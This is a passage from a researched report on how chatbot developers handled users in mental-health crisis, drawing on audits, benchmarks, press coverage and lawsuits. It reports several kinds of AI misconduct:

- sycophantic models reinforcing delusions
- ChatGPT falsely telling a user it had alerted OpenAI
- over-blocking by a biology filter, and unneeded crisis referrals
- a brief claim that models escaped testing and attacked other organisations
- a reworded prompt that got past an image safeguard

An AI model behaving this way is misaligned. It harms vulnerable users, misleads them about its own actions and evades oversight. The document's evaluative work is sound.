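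OpenAI rolled back a bad update to GPT-4o, but this did not make the model safe. Versions of GPT-4o still did badly in independent tests more than a year later. OpenAI made its larger changes in the autumn of 2025.

### Retraining, rerouting and banners

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, by then GPT-5, after working with the more than 170 clinicians mentioned earlier. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to recognising distress in a conversation and telling good replies from bad ones. Clinicians checked the company's definitions, wrote model answers and rated the replies of different versions. In one published example, a user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and asks whether he could talk to a friend or a doctor.

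OpenAI also began to reroute sensitive conversations to safer models. Anthropic's biology filter reroutes requests too, but it does so to withhold the more capable model's knowledge, whereas a person in crisis needs whichever model behaves best. Rerouting can't help unless software detects the distress, so a user who only hints at it may stay with the original model.

Software separate from the model can show a banner with a crisis line, whatever the model writes. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and offer support in real time. Banners may be most of the protection that the consumer apps add. Transluce had permission to compare the apps with the versions that programmers connect to directly through an API. It found that, apart from the banners, the models were generally no safer in the apps.

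That result makes API tests a more useful guide to what ordinary users see, but only for the models and dates that Transluce covered. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in their consumer form, warns against relying on API tests alone. It also reports that one API version completely reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart, so a good result may not last even if the model's name stays the same.

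### Age prediction and parental alerts

ChatGPT has extra protections for teenagers, but OpenAI first has to work out which users are teenagers. Since January 2026 it has used a model to estimate a user's age from the age they gave, the topics they discuss, when they are active and how long they have had the account. OpenAI applies the teenage settings to accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through an outside identity service. A more sensitive system would identify more minors, but it would also push more adults to hand over identity documents.

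Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* tried to trigger the switch to teenage settings on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and they told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts switched. A week may be too short for a system that depends partly on long-term habits. Still, a stated age of 13 is about as strong a signal as a child can give, and a parent who saw ChatGPT acknowledge it might wrongly assume that the protections were on.

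Parental alerts, introduced in September 2025, work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders on 10 September 2026. To find out what triggers them, the institute's testers posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The testers used the new linked accounts described earlier and received no alerts.

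OpenAI told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and it has since added this to its help pages. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the waiting period may explain some of the missing alerts but not all. The wait would hardly matter to a family that linked its accounts months ago, but a parent who links them one evening because a child seems desperate could receive no alert when it is most needed.

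In its other tests, which ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a build-up of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is. That is plausible, but four alerts are too few to establish it. Testers could check by disclosing a crisis for the first time on accounts with months of ordinary homework conversations.

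Alerts can also do harm. One of the fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a message to him might have put her in more danger. A trained reviewer might notice that danger where software would not, but reviewers need time. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the child-safety advocate Josh Golin doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to review each troubling chat properly. He wanted to know how many chats the company flags each day, how many staff review them and how long they spend on each.

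### How did OpenAI measure its progress?

When OpenAI described the October 2025 update, it estimated that inadequate replies, meaning any that did not fully follow its own guides, had become 65% to 80% less common. It measured progress on real conversations, had clinicians rate replies to difficult ones, and used automated scoring on more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject.

| Subject | Fall in inadequate replies, real conversations | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Good replies in the automated test, before and after |
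|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The headline figure comes from the first column of results. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, just as Anthropic did not for its 85% reduction in biology fallbacks, so outsiders cannot tell how many inadequate replies remain. The figure also covers only the conversations that OpenAI's software detects. If the software misses a user who only hints at suicide, a bad reply to that user is not counted before or after the update. The improvement could be real for users who express distress openly but much smaller for those who only hint at it.

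The clinicians found a smaller improvement, partly because they compared the new model with GPT-4o. The automated tests compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The clinicians also rated deliberately difficult cases and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreement makes two models look more alike than they are, because it adds errors to the better model's score and removes some from the worse one's. The true improvement on those cases may therefore be larger than 39% to 52%. Still, those figures rest on the judgement of psychiatrists and psychologists, which makes them a more cautious guide than the headline figure.

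The long-conversation problem also seemed to shrink. OpenAI tested its models on realistic situations in which they were likely to fail, and estimated that the newest ones stayed more than 95% reliable as conversations grew longer. This was another internal test, so outsiders could not repeat it.

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, a test of mental health conversations that outsiders can use. Most earlier tests dealt mainly with emergencies, so OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop one that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), it contains 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria for marking the replies, about four per conversation.

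An open test lets other people check a developer's results and dispute the test's criteria. Researchers have already compared models using part of HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test of medical answers that several developers use. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinicians helped select 610 conversations relevant to mental health, and three AI judges from different companies marked the replies of 20 models. The leading models were statistically tied. However, a developer can train its next model on an open test's published questions, and a high score may then reflect only that training.

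### What did independent testers find?

Transluce's August 2026 study is the broadest comparison of old and new models. Its simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and many were deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

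The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide in these conversations, and they directed people to human help much more often than older ones had. They also reinforced delusions or mania far less often than three older models, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. But the newest models' rates still ranged from about 2% to about 36%, so a person with delusions is much safer with some of them than with others. The companies had removed the older models from their apps, so Transluce could test them only through APIs, and they may have behaved differently in the apps.

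Many of the remaining failures began with a practical request, such as for help with a farewell note or a story that was plainly about the user's own death. Axios reports that the same reply increasingly contained both help and harm, such as advice to seek support followed by the requested material. This is some progress, since older models more often supplied the material with no warning, but adding a hotline number to a farewell note does not make the note safe.

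OpenAI told Axios that the study showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Google said Gemini continued to improve. Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards work and where they could be better.

Moore and colleagues used real conversations instead of simulated users. They gave each model 589 excerpts from the 18 users' transcripts and had it write the next reply. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original chatbots had. But so did GPT-4o when they reran it, although it had written most of the original replies. The researchers had chosen these conversations because they went badly, and a second attempt at an unusually bad conversation will usually go better. The rerun also lacked features of the real product, such as its memory of earlier chats. It is therefore fairer to compare newer models with the rerun than with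 the original replies. In that comparison, some of the behaviours became less common in newer and larger models, but others did not.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 combinations of 33 models and various settings on the same 200 fictional patients. Some patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drugs, and others were at no risk. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, which means asking for the information needed to understand the danger, averaged only 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A chatbot that offers sympathy and a phone number but asks no questions cannot tell whether someone has had a passing suicidal thought or plans to act on it that night.

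GPT-4o played the patients in this study and also rated the replies. It rated them well, matching the clinicians' agreed rating on 94.2% of items, while individual clinicians matched one another on 89.4%. Its simulated patients are harder to trust. Vowels and colleagues checked their realism only against conversations with real people who showed no sign of risk, so nobody knows how closely the suicidal patients resembled real ones.

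Psychologists who posed as users found a similar gap between obvious and subtle distress. Almost all the models they tested struggled with the subtler signs, and the advice tended to get worse in long conversations, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic, the company that ran the test, is paid to advise the leading developers on such conversations, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems. Its findings nevertheless agree with those of other testers.

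### Why did Common Sense Media reach a harsher verdict?

Less than six weeks after Transluce reported large improvements, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The institute had run the same tests before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis referral. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what help ChatGPT suggested.

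| Suggestion in ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the third row. The fall of three percentage points in that row is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger, about 20 prompts. For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share that offered any resource stayed at 88%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not have caused these falls. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from makers of the technology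 it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

The two organisations agree about the most dangerous behaviour. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT did not directly assist suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and the clinical reviewers often thought the substance of its replies was good. The verdicts differ mainly because Transluce tested whether new models were better than old ones, while the institute tested whether one product met a fixed standard, a referral in at least 95% of the cases that needed one. A chatbot whose failure rate fell from 80% to 10% would have improved enormously but would still miss that standard.

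They also counted different mistakes. If ChatGPT wrote a farewell note and added a hotline number, the institute's referral count would record a success, while Transluce would also record the harmful help. A kind, sensible reply that didn't mention outside help would fail the referral count, even if it encouraged nothing harmful. Neither measure is enough alone, because a person in danger needs the chatbot both to avoid making things worse and to direct them to someone who can help.

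The overall ratings also follow different rules. Instead of averaging its results, the institute gives its lowest safety rating to a product that fails to detect even one of the most severe harms. ChatGPT missed the 95% mark on three of the five: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. The institute also judged parts of the product that Transluce's conversations did not test, including the parental alerts. Its report is therefore more useful to a parent deciding whether to rely on those alerts, while Transluce's is more useful for judging whether developers have learned to build better models, because it covers many models over two years.

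However, a strict standard for referrals can lead to unnecessary ones. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists thought none of the prompts needed them. A teenager who keeps seeing hotline numbers for minor problems may stop reading them. ChatGPT therefore both missed necessary referrals and made unnecessary ones, and more referrals across the board would not fix that.

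Some of the changes after the launch look worse than the referral figures. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 serious prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. Vowels and colleagues found that models differed most in asking such questions. OpenAI may have wanted shorter replies, or fewer questions that keep a teenager talking. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still ended crisis replies with offers to continue the conversation, even after losing a useful safety check.

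ChatGPT's handling of emotional dependence had barely changed. OpenAI's new rules for users under 18 tell the model not to suggest that it has feelings for them. Testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects before and after the launch, and most replies were essentially the same. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." One such reply probably does little damage, but a lonely teenager might read hundreds.

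### Are fewer people being hurt?

Better replies should prevent some harm, because a chatbot that agrees with a psychotic person's delusion is probably worse for them than one that gently questions it. How much harm they prevent is much less certain. A person whom one chatbot refuses to encourage may recover, look for encouragement elsewhere or carry on as before.

Researchers have established little about whether chatbots have become safer for people in distress. For a review published in August 2026, researchers searched five databases and found 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots built on large language models. The papers described 22 kinds of harm, but according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users. Without a starting rate, nobody can say how far the harm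 has fallen.

Research on real users' wellbeing comes closer to answering the question. Vowels and colleagues cite work that links wellbeing to heavy chatbot use and very personal conversations, in ways that depend on users' offline social lives. Like the hospital cases described earlier, this association does not show that chatbots were the cause. The research also doesn't compare safer and less safe versions of a chatbot, as an evaluation of the developers' work would need to do.

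A developer could make that comparison when it releases an update by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users first. A few weeks later, it could ask those who agreed to take part how they were, or check their hospital records with their permission. Suppose that one in 1,000 users with signs of suicidal thinking would attempt suicide within a month, and that the new version would prevent a fifth of those attempts. The trial would need about 350,000 such users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could recruit that many, but OpenAI's estimates imply that more than twice the required total use ChatGPT in a single week.

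Withholding a safer version from half the users for a month would raise an ethical objection. But developers often release updates in stages anyway, and a trial could stop early if one group was clearly doing worse. The trial would also need far fewer people if researchers measured something more common than suicide attempts, such as lost sleep, contact with friends or whether a person sought treatment.

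In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for independent research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). Grants can pay for interviews, surveys and better tests, but a trial comparing two versions of ChatGPT among its real users would also need OpenAI to decide who gets which version.

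## Does public pressure change what companies do?

Developers often change a chatbot soon after a damaging news story. But they change their chatbots all the time, so some of those changes would have happened anyway. Judging whether a story caused a change requires some idea of what the company would have done without it. The best attempts to work that out are studies of an older kind of AI and of ordinary workplaces.

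### Naming companies in public

In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. All three products did worst on women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results privately in December and publicly named the companies the following February. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

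| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors in May 2017 | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

The differences between groups shrank too. The gap between Microsoft's error rates for its worst and best groups fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5. Megvii's fell from 33.7 points to 3.6, and IBM's from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon's software misidentified the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women. The named companies could not have trained their software on the test photographs, because the researchers had not released them.

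The weakness of this comparison is that the table has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos. They may not have improved over the year, or they may have improved as much as the others from a worse start. Both made fewer errors in 2018 than IBM and Megvii did in 2017. Publicity can also reach companies that an audit does not name. The head of Kairos said the research had inspired a new algorithm, which the company released that October, according to Biometric Update.

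Amazon also updated its software after the second audit named it, which strengthens the case that public pressure works. But *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's software performed most equally across groups when guessing gender, the one task on which the audits had publicly tested them. Companies may fix the problems outsiders measure and leave similar ones alone.

The economist Matthew Johnson had a better comparison. In 2009 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. A workplace fined $41,000 would usually get bad publicity and one fined $39,000 would not, although the two were probably about equally dangerous. Johnson compared what then happened at other workplaces near those fined just above and just below the cutoff.

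Johnson's 2017 working paper found that an OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Earlier research found that an inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), the published version of the working paper, estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The working paper put the figure at 40 or more, so the number depends heavily on the method, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release. Injuries also fell, which is rare evidence that publicity kept people from getting hurt.

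Chatbot companies differ from these workplaces in important ways. OSHA had already inspected and fined the companies it publicised, so managers who read about a neighbouring company may have feared an inspection more than bad publicity. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to head off costly demands from their workers, and told the American Economic Association that social media might partly fill the role that unions and local newspapers once played. Bad publicity may do little unless somebody can impose consequences on the company. For a chatbot developer, that could be users who leave, parents, business customers, legislators or its own researchers.

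### Chatbot companies under pressure

No study of chatbots has a cutoff or comparison group as good as these. The order of events is still informative, especially where reporters have learned what a company was planning beforehand.

| What outsiders did | What the company did | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: a mother sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death | October 2025: Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chat for minors | One year |
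| April 2025: users mocked an update to GPT-4o for its flattery | OpenAI withdrew the update | A few days |
| August 2025: users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for some users | One day |
| Late August 2025: parents sued OpenAI over their 16-year-old son's death | 2 September: OpenAI announced new protections, and parental controls followed that month | About a week |
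| June 2026: biologists complained about Claude Fable 5's filter | August 2026: Anthropic made the filter less strict | Two months |
| June 2026: the BBC asked OpenAI about graphic images | OpenAI added a safeguard | Before the story ran |

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 chatbot update is the clearest case of public pressure working. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports stronger internal doubts than OpenAI did. It says the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned against the release, but managers approved it because test users had come back more often. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the problem before the launch and went ahead. The main thing that changed over the following weekend was the public's reaction. The company then restored its March version, which also flattered users, but less extremely.

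#### OpenAI's parental controls

The parental controls are harder to explain because so much happened in the weeks before OpenAI announced them. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists these events. Sophie Rottenberg's mother had written in The New York Times about her daughter's death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

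OpenAI had also begun to act before it made the announcement. A column dated 26 August in Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed the company's admission that ChatGPT had been "too agreeable" and its promises to detect crises better and reduce sycophancy. No company develops parental controls in a week, so the lawsuit probably affected the date of the announcement more than the idea. Fear of liability would have had the same effect as fear of bad publicity, since a company being sued over one teenager's death has a strong reason to show that it is protecting other teenagers. The lawsuit and the press coverage came at the same time, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

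A smaller feature, ChatGPT's reminder to take a break, gives better evidence. In March 2025 OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of heavy ChatGPT users, which gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to a passage of the New York Times investigation reproduced by the MIT Media Lab, they were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. The company didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. The idea came from OpenAI's own safety researchers, but those reports seem to have made it a higher priority.

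#### Character.AI and the smaller cases

Character.AI's ban took effect in November 2025. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but it had faced the first lawsuit for a year without taking this step. In the weeks before the ban, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to bar minors from using AI companions. The prospect of new law explains the timing at least as well as news coverage does. Publicity may have contributed indirectly, since bereaved parents who spoke in public helped to interest legislators.

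Anthropic admitted when it launched Fable 5 that the biology filter was stricter than ideal, so it would probably have revised the filter even if no one had complained. The biologists' complaints may have made the revision more urgent.

The case of ChatGPT's graphic images resembles what happened with face analysis. Mindgard, a British security company, found that a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt made ChatGPT produce such images. OpenAI told the BBC it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt", but Mindgard said that further small changes still produced worrying material, according to bdnews24 (2026). When a journalist brings a company one example, the company may fix little more than that.

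ChatGPT for Teens is a more recent test of outside pressure. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media published findings on 8 October 2026 that the service failed in five areas. OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT at about the same time, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). A company can hardly assemble such a report in a few days, so OpenAI must have started earlier, perhaps knowing that critical findings were on the way. Only a modest change can be traced to the testers with some confidence, which is that OpenAI added mention of the three-hour wait before parental alerts start working to its help pages.

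A December 2025 opinion piece in Psychiatric Times expressed suspicion that reforms made under "media shaming and lawsuits" would be more performative than real. Later tests partly support this. OpenAI could show its parental alerts to worried families, but the alerts often failed. Retraining the model made its replies much better, though few users would have noticed the retraining.

### Reporting from inside the companies

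Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, but they need employees, leaked documents or users' own records to learn how a company handles what it sees. Some of the most useful journalism on mental health has drawn on such sources. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI had investigators searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how common the disturbing conversations were.

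OpenAI also employs a small team to read worrying chats. A Pulitzer Center article featuring a former member describes how the team cannot keep up with millions of messages. This is a staffing problem, and publicizing it lets parents and legislators ask for specific figures, such as the number of reviewers or how long it takes for a person to see a dangerous message, though OpenAI is not obliged to answer.

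Other reporting pushes OpenAI the opposite way. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, to improve the models. This work is separate from the safety team's. A reader of both stories could reasonably want OpenAI to read fewer chats and also to notice every user in danger. Axios reported that OpenAI cited privacy in September 2025 as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

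The same dilemma arose in the case of an 18-year-old who killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to Futurism, senior OpenAI staff had seen her conversations with ChatGPT and debated whether to tell the police, but did not. Victims are suing, and Mother Jones (2026) quotes their allegation that OpenAI knew an attack was coming. A court may settle what the staff knew, but the public learned of such debates only because somebody described this one.

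Users can share their own chat logs with outside researchers. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged. Steven Adler, whose earlier work as a safety researcher at OpenAI had taught him what to look for, studied the complete conversation and published an analysis. Fortune (2025) reports that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly given Brooks false information about its own workings, including that it had alerted OpenAI to the conversation. This method can expose a fault in detail, but it depends on a user who recovers, keeps the chats and agrees to share them.

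#### When employees object

Johnson's finding about unions suggests that employees could be an important source of pressure. Few unions represent AI researchers, but the researchers are scarce and expensive, and rival companies want to hire them. The record at OpenAI so far is not encouraging. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. The executives wanted testing to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The warning was not about weapons or mental health, but it presumably reached the same managers who would receive warnings about those harms.

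In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports their warning that other safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because a nervous employee cannot easily tell whether sharing a concern would count as mishandling information.

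### Which harms get attention?

People respond to stories about individuals. When the campaigner Imran Ahmed's organisation tested ChatGPT with invented teenage profiles, the chatbot wrote three suicide notes for one of them, a 13-year-old girl, including one addressed to her parents. Ahmed told an interviewer, "I started crying." PBS reports that ChatGPT also frequently offered helpful information in the test, such as a crisis hotline, but people are likely to remember the notes better. The notes show that this failure can happen, but they don't show how often it does.

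Lawsuits give a similarly selective view at first. OpenAI says that the Raine family's complaint quoted portions of Adam's chats that need more context, and the company has submitted further details about his mental health and circumstances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but the first news stories about a case do usually rely on material the plaintiff selected.

Harms that don't involve a death or a dramatic transcript can get too little attention. OpenAI estimates that emotional attachment to ChatGPT is about as common as signs of suicidal planning, but the lawsuits and investigations that prompted its announcements were about deaths and delusions. That may be one reason OpenAI has done so little about dependence in ChatGPT for Teens. Another may be that dependent users keep using the product.

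Pressure can stop once a company has removed what people were complaining about. After the April 2025 rollback ended the mockery, OpenAI left its larger changes until the autumn, after newspapers had reported the deaths. OSHA could keep up the pressure by issuing press releases as long as it found violations, whereas a newspaper will rarely run the same story about the same chatbot every month.

Public pressure can also make companies too cautious. A death after a long conversation with a chatbot makes the news, but a refusal that leaves a lonely teenager with nobody to talk to almost never does, so a company worried about headlines will tend to refuse too often. Character.AI's ban fits this pattern, since it ended open-ended chat for every minor, including any who had benefited from it. But there is little evidence that publicity generally leads to over-blocking. At Anthropic, the loudest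 complaints came from people whom the filter had blocked and who wanted it relaxed.

### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

In August 2025 public pressure led OpenAI to bring back a less safe model, GPT-4o. Users had complained in April that GPT-4o flattered them too much, but when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, many users found the new model cold. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* describes GPT-5's tone as "muted" and reports that the backlash forced OpenAI to partly restore GPT-4o within 24 hours. Paying subscribers could then choose it again.

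In Transluce's tests, GPT-4o reinforced delusions far more often than newer models did. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on the study of heavy users found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to the extract reproduced by the MIT Media Lab. The users who most wanted GPT-4o back probably included some who were unhealthily attached to it, and those users had the most to gain from the change.

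Still, the users had a point. OpenAI had taken away something they relied on with very little warning, and suddenly losing a source of comfort can itself hurt someone who is lonely or unwell. A gradual withdrawal, with help for people who were struggling, might have been kinder and safer. A developer that responds only to the volume of complaints cannot tell whether users miss a model because it was useful or because it flattered them. To find out, it would have to look at how they were doing with each model.

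OpenAI satisfied these users in one day but took months to act on the suggestion of break reminders. The cost of giving in probably mattered more than the strength of the pressure. NYU Stern notes that a chatbot's friendliness drives engagement and revenue, so bringing GPT-4o back suited the business, whereas reminding users to take a break does not. Public pressure is likely to work fastest when people ask for something the company already wants to do.

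### Can public debate work for biological misuse?

Journalists writing about biological weapons have to leave out the details that would let readers judge the danger for themselves. When experts and companies disagreed about The New York Times' transcripts, ordinary readers had no way to tell who was right. Journalists also have no bereaved family to interview unless an attack has already happened.

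How a company handles dangerous requests is much easier to report safely than the dangerous information itself. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by The Decoder, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that employees thought even high-school biology students could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Readers can ask whether OpenAI should have reported them without seeing a recipe, and legislators could make such reporting mandatory.

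Outside testers may also have directly caused some narrow changes. The New York Times reported that Gemini and Claude had begun refusing particular kinds of request, and OpenAI's safeguard against graphic images was similarly limited.

The face-analysis audit suggests a better method. Buolamwini and Gebru warned the companies privately about seven weeks before publishing the error rates, and they withheld the test photographs. Biosecurity testers can similarly tell a developer exactly which requests got through and later publish only the share that did. SecureBio's tracker already publishes refusal rates. A ranking would point attackers to the weakest model, as a list of careless DNA suppliers would point them to the weakest supplier, so testers should give the company time to improve before publishing a bad score.

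It is less clear who would punish a company for that score. Parents may cancel a subscription when they read that a chatbot encouraged suicide, but few customers will leave because it answers too many questions about viruses. Biologists may leave if it refuses too many of theirs, so commercial pressure favours weaker biology filters. Officials and legislators are the readers most likely to act on a bad score, and public debate about biological misuse probably has to influence them to change what companies do.

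Work on the more visible harm may also help address others. OpenAI built a system that gives ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier warning signs, so it can identify users whose risk becomes clear only over several conversations. The system now covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology, where a single question can also look harmless.

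## What have courts and regulators achieved for chatbot users?

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot company must pay for a user's death or illness. Judges have let some cases go forward and companies have settled others, but most of what the public has heard about is still only alleged.

| Case | Filed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Most claims survived an early ruling; settled in January 2026 |
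| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | No verdict reported |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | January 2026 | No verdict reported; the company is bankrupt |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | No verdict reported |
| Eight more states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | No verdict reported |

### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, his parents noticed that he was withdrawing, took him to a therapist and eventually took away his phone, but the therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

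Garcia sued the company, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025) therefore did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

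Much depended on whether the app was a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, whereas someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected such claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had accepted a claim that the Lyft app was defective because it distracted a driver, who then hit someone. That claim was about the app's design, not the information it displayed.

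Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. The app counted as a product where Garcia objected to its design, but not where she objected to the ideas its characters expressed. Her design objections included allegations that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to block indecent content, and had characters that stuttered and said "uhm" like real people.

The line between a chatbot's design and its words is easy to draw for a missing age check but much harder for sycophancy. A family could argue that a chatbot agrees with delusions because of a mistake in its training, as happened with GPT-4o. The company could reply that the chatbot's words harmed the user, and both descriptions would be true. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot's human manner, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage emotional bonds. These are design choices, but users experience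 them through what the chatbot writes.

Conway also found that the company could owe Sewell a duty of care, because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk the company could control. She let Garcia go ahead with claims that the company had failed to warn users and deceived them, but rejected a claim that it had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

#### Did the judge rule that chatbots have no free speech?

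The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including the right to receive it. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's lawsuit would violate its users' right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that a company may defend its customers' rights, as a beer seller once did for young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But at that stage of the case, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

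The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and social media, which have constitutional protection, but Conway thought it had not explained why the comparison held. She wanted to know whether the chatbots' output expressed anything. She cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

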